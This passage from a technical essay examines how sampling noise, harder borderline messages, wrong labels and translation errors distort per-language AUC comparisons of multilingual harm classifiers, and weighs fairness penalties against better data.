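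Dividing the same data into more groups also increases the apparent spread in AUC, because each group is smaller and its estimate is noisier. A classifier can therefore look less even when audited in 119 languages than in 12. Leaving out the smallest groups would reduce the noise, but Lum and colleagues warn that this could further marginalise people whom developers already neglect.

The correction is too large when every language has translations of the same messages, as in PolyGuardPrompts. A sample that happens to contain hard messages then lowers AUC in every language, which doesn't create a gap. If sampling errors have a correlation of 0.8 between languages, only a fifth of the sampling variance contributes to differences between them. Hanley and McNeil make a similar point about two scanners tested on the same patients. A developer can account for this correlation by resampling each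 message together with all its translations.

In the kidney data, noise alone could explain the differences in AUC between hospitals. At the weakest penalty, the held-out AUCs for the six hospitals ranged from 0.604 to 0.725, so their variance was at most 0.0044. Given the hospitals' sizes, the average sampling variance would be about 0.0045 even if every hospital had the highest injury rate, and more at the actual rates. The corrected variance is therefore zero. The markers may still have worked better in some hospitals than in others, but these data can't show it. Some of the evening-out that Meisner and colleagues expect from the penalty may be a reduction in noise. They do warn that AUCs from small centres can be highly variable. Weighting centres by their number of cases roughly halves the noise compared with equal weights.

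### Noise in the penalty

The 17 languages in the earlier example have equal true AUCs, so the penalty should be zero. But if the developer trains on samples of that size with a penalty weight of 31.6, the penalty takes about 0.043 off the objective on average. By chance, about a third of the languages will have an estimated AUC high enough for a negative multiplier, so training will push their AUCs down to remove differences that don't exist.

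Guard developers often have much more data than this. *HaloGuard 1.0* has an average of about 5,300 harmful training examples for each of its seven African languages, which would give a standard error of about 0.003. But a guard learns from mini-batches, and even a batch of 374 messages, split evenly across 17 languages, might have only 2 harmful and 20 harmless messages in each. At a true AUC of 0.90, the standard error for each language would then be 0.15, and noise alone would add about 0.68 to the penalty, which is large given that AUC can't exceed 1.

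Averaging over many batches doesn't remove this error. Squaring makes deviations in both directions positive, so they don't cancel. Training therefore minimises the true variance plus the sampling variance, and rewards any change that makes batch AUCs less noisy, whether or not it makes AUC more even across languages.

A developer could use two independent batches and multiply each language's deviation from the average in one batch by its deviation in the other. The errors in the two batches are unrelated, so the product equals the true squared deviation on average, though any single product is still very noisy. The developer could instead pool the latest 100 batches, which would cut the standard error from 0.15 to about 0.015, but some of those scores would come from older versions of the model.

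Subtracting a fixed estimate of the sampling variance wouldn't help during training, because the gradient of a constant is zero. The correction is more useful before training, to decide whether there is enough real variation to penalise.

### Harder messages

A real difference in AUC between groups is not necessarily a fault in the classifier. Suppose that every message is either clear, meaning the text shows whether it is harmful, or borderline, meaning the text does not. Half of the borderline messages are harmful, and language A has fewer borderline messages than language B.

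| Language | Clearly harmful | Borderline, harmful | Borderline, harmless | Clearly harmless | Best possible AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.98 |
| B | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.875 |

The best possible classifier scores clearly harmful messages 1, borderline ones 0.5 and clearly harmless ones 0 in both languages. The AUC gap of 0.105 comes entirely from the different mix of messages in each language. No classifier can rank the messages in B better from their text, so a variance penalty can narrow the gap only by making the ranking in A worse.

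Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, prove that the best possible predictor doesn't generally perform equally well in groups that differ in this way. They suggest reweighting the data so that the groups have the same mix. In the example, multiplying the weight of A's borderline messages by 2.5 and the weight of its clear messages by 0.625 gives A the same mix as B. A's AUC then drops to 0.875, equal to B's.

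They tried this on US census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Reweighting explained more of the differences between groups when the model predicted income than when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance. For insurance, adding each person's group to the model's inputs improved its predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the same personal details were related to enrolment differently in different groups.

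The method can also hide a classifier's flaws. Suppose a guard was trained on little slang, and slang is common in B but rare in A. If the guard ranks slang messages equally badly in both languages, matching the share of slang removes the gap. A developer might then conclude that messages in B are inherently harder, even though training on more slang would improve the ranking. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't distinguish poor fit from real difficulty.

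Languages pose a further problem because no Hindi message has an exact English counterpart. Pfohl and colleagues show that when groups have almost no inputs in common, controlling for the input attributes any difference in performance to the inputs. A developer has to match messages on something that languages share, such as the category of harm or the original message that was translated.

### Whether more data would help

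Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a difference in error rates between two groups into three parts:

$$\text{gap}=\big|(N_0-N_1)+(B_0-B_1)+(V_0-V_1)\big|$$

*N* is noise, the error that even the best possible classifier would make. *B* is bias, the extra error from a model that can't represent the right answer. *V* is variance, the extra error that depends on which training examples the developer collected. The split doesn't carry over exactly to AUC, which compares pairs of examples, but it still helps in choosing a remedy. A more flexible model reduces bias, and more training data reduces variance. Noise falls only if the model gets more information, such as the earlier messages in a conversation.

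Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise differs between groups, no model can equalise their error rates without adding bias or variance. Closing the gap then means making avoidable mistakes in at least one group.

They suggest training on subsets of different sizes to see whether more data would help. Error usually falls along a curve of the form $\alpha n^{-\beta}+\delta$, where *n* is the number of examples and $\delta$ is the error that remains however much data the developer collects. Suppose the error rate in Swahili follows $0.08+2/\sqrt{n}$. It would be 18% with 400 examples, 13% with 1,600 and 10% with 10,000. If the English error rate also levels off at 8%, more Swahili data could close the gap. If it levels off at 4%, a gap of four percentage points will remain. But the final level is hard to estimate because real datasets are usually too small to reach it.

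### Wrong labels

Wrong labels can create a gap between languages that the classifier ranks equally well. If a share *m* of the messages labelled harmful are really typical harmless messages, the measured AUC is

$$(1-m)A+\frac m2$$

A classifier with a true AUC of 0.95 would score 0.95 in a language with perfect labels but 0.905 in one where a tenth of the examples labelled harmful are actually benign.

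HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which the guard had disagreed with an English benchmark. They judged the benchmark wrong in 731 (51.5%) and the guard wrong in 648, with 41 too ambiguous to settle. The benchmark was wrong in 77% of the guard's apparent misses but only 3% of its false alarms. Prompts the benchmark had labelled harmful included requests for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you" and for a plan for world domination. Correcting the labels cut the smaller model's measured miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

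The true improvement is probably smaller. The developers judged the labels against HaloGuard's own written policy, which the guard had learned in training. They also reviewed only disagreements between the guard and the benchmark, so they couldn't find cases in which both were wrong.

Wrong labels also probably don't explain HaloGuard's results in Hindi and Thai, where the main problem is false alarms. The review covered only English, but if the pattern is similar in other languages, nearly all of those false alarms are the guard's mistakes. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes them partly to a shortage of harmful training examples in Indic and Southeast Asian languages, but its own figures don't support this. Harmful examples make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, but only 26.7% of the European data, and the guard raises far fewer false alarms in European languages.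 A shortage of harmful examples would also normally lower the harm scores the guard gives in a language, which would produce fewer false alarms.

Annotators who apply a policy differently don't always lower AUC within a language. Suppose that annotators in two languages agree on which messages are worse than others, but those in one language use a lower threshold for calling a message harmful. A classifier that ranks messages by severity still has an AUC of 1 in both languages. Cross-language AUC falls, because a mild message labelled harmful in one language may score below a worse message labelled harmless in the other. Within-language AUC falls when annotators disagree about which kinds of message are worse, for example if one team labels all swearing as abuse but the classifier gives some of it low scores.

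### Translated test items

When developers translate a test set, they usually copy the labels from the original, so a bad translation can make a label wrong. Filtering out bad translations can also distort the test. Abdullahi and colleagues dropped items with low translation scores from UbuntuGuard, which removed 290 of 388 items in Igbo and none of 313 in Akan. If the remaining Igbo items are simpler than the ones removed, guards will look better in Igbo than they are.

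The most detailed study of translation and safety concerns chatbots' replies, not harm classifiers. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, sent 315 harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 model configurations, ten times each, and collected 1.9 million replies. Another model judged whether each reply was safe. They analysed the results with a method from educational testing, which treats chatbots as students and prompts as exam questions:

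$$P(\text{safe})=\text{logistic}\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})]\big)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the general safety of chatbot *j*, and $\delta_{jL}$ is how much safer or less safe it is in language *L*. $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of prompt *i* in English, $\gamma_L$ is the general difficulty of language *L*, and $\tau_{iL}$ is any extra difficulty of prompt *i* in that language. The parameter $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply prompt *i* separates safer chatbots from less safe ones.

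Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe replies more often in English than in any other language. These included all 16 versions of Grok, which gave unsafe replies 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, but it accounted for some of the extreme cases. Among the 50 prompts with the largest $\tau$, Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations, including one that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated prompts that also had extreme values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of these prompts mentioned things specific to the United States, such as the FBI. Because there were so few cases, Zhang and colleagues call such mismatches a plausible but unconfirmed factor.

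The paper's AUC of 0.940 measures how well the statistical model predicts which replies are safe. The paper's translation figures are more relevant to a harm classifier. Native speakers rated 40 of 945 translations as poor or unintelligible. If all 40 had lost their harmful meaning but kept their harmful label, a true AUC of 0.95 would drop to about 0.93. Translation errors at that rate could explain a small gap between languages, but not one as large as Perspective's 0.158 gap between English and Indonesian.

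### Better data or a different objective

Chen and colleagues conclude that developers should examine the data before they constrain the model. They think trading accuracy for evenness makes sense only if the model is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure anything else that would help. Lum and colleagues add that an exaggerated gap can lead a developer to retrain a model unnecessarily and make it worse for every group.

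The opposing argument is that when a guard wrongly blocks an Indonesian user, it doesn't matter to her whether the cause was a shortage of data or an ambiguous message. Better data may also take years to collect, and in the meantime attackers can use the language in which the guard is weakest. Pfohl and colleagues describe work that applies this view in training by maximising performance in the worst-served group.

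This argument is convincing for real errors, but errors that appear only because of a small sample or a wrong test label don't affect users. Wrong training labels are worse, because an objective that gives a language more weight will also teach the model more of the labelling mistakes in that language. The argument also favours a power mean over the variance penalty, which can reward the model for making more errors in the best-served group.

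Even when training can't improve the ranking, a platform can reduce the harm to users. In the example with borderline messages, moderators could use context that the classifier doesn't see. Half of the messages in B are borderline, compared with a fifth in A, so sending every borderline message to a moderator would require 2.5 times as many reviews per message in B as in A.
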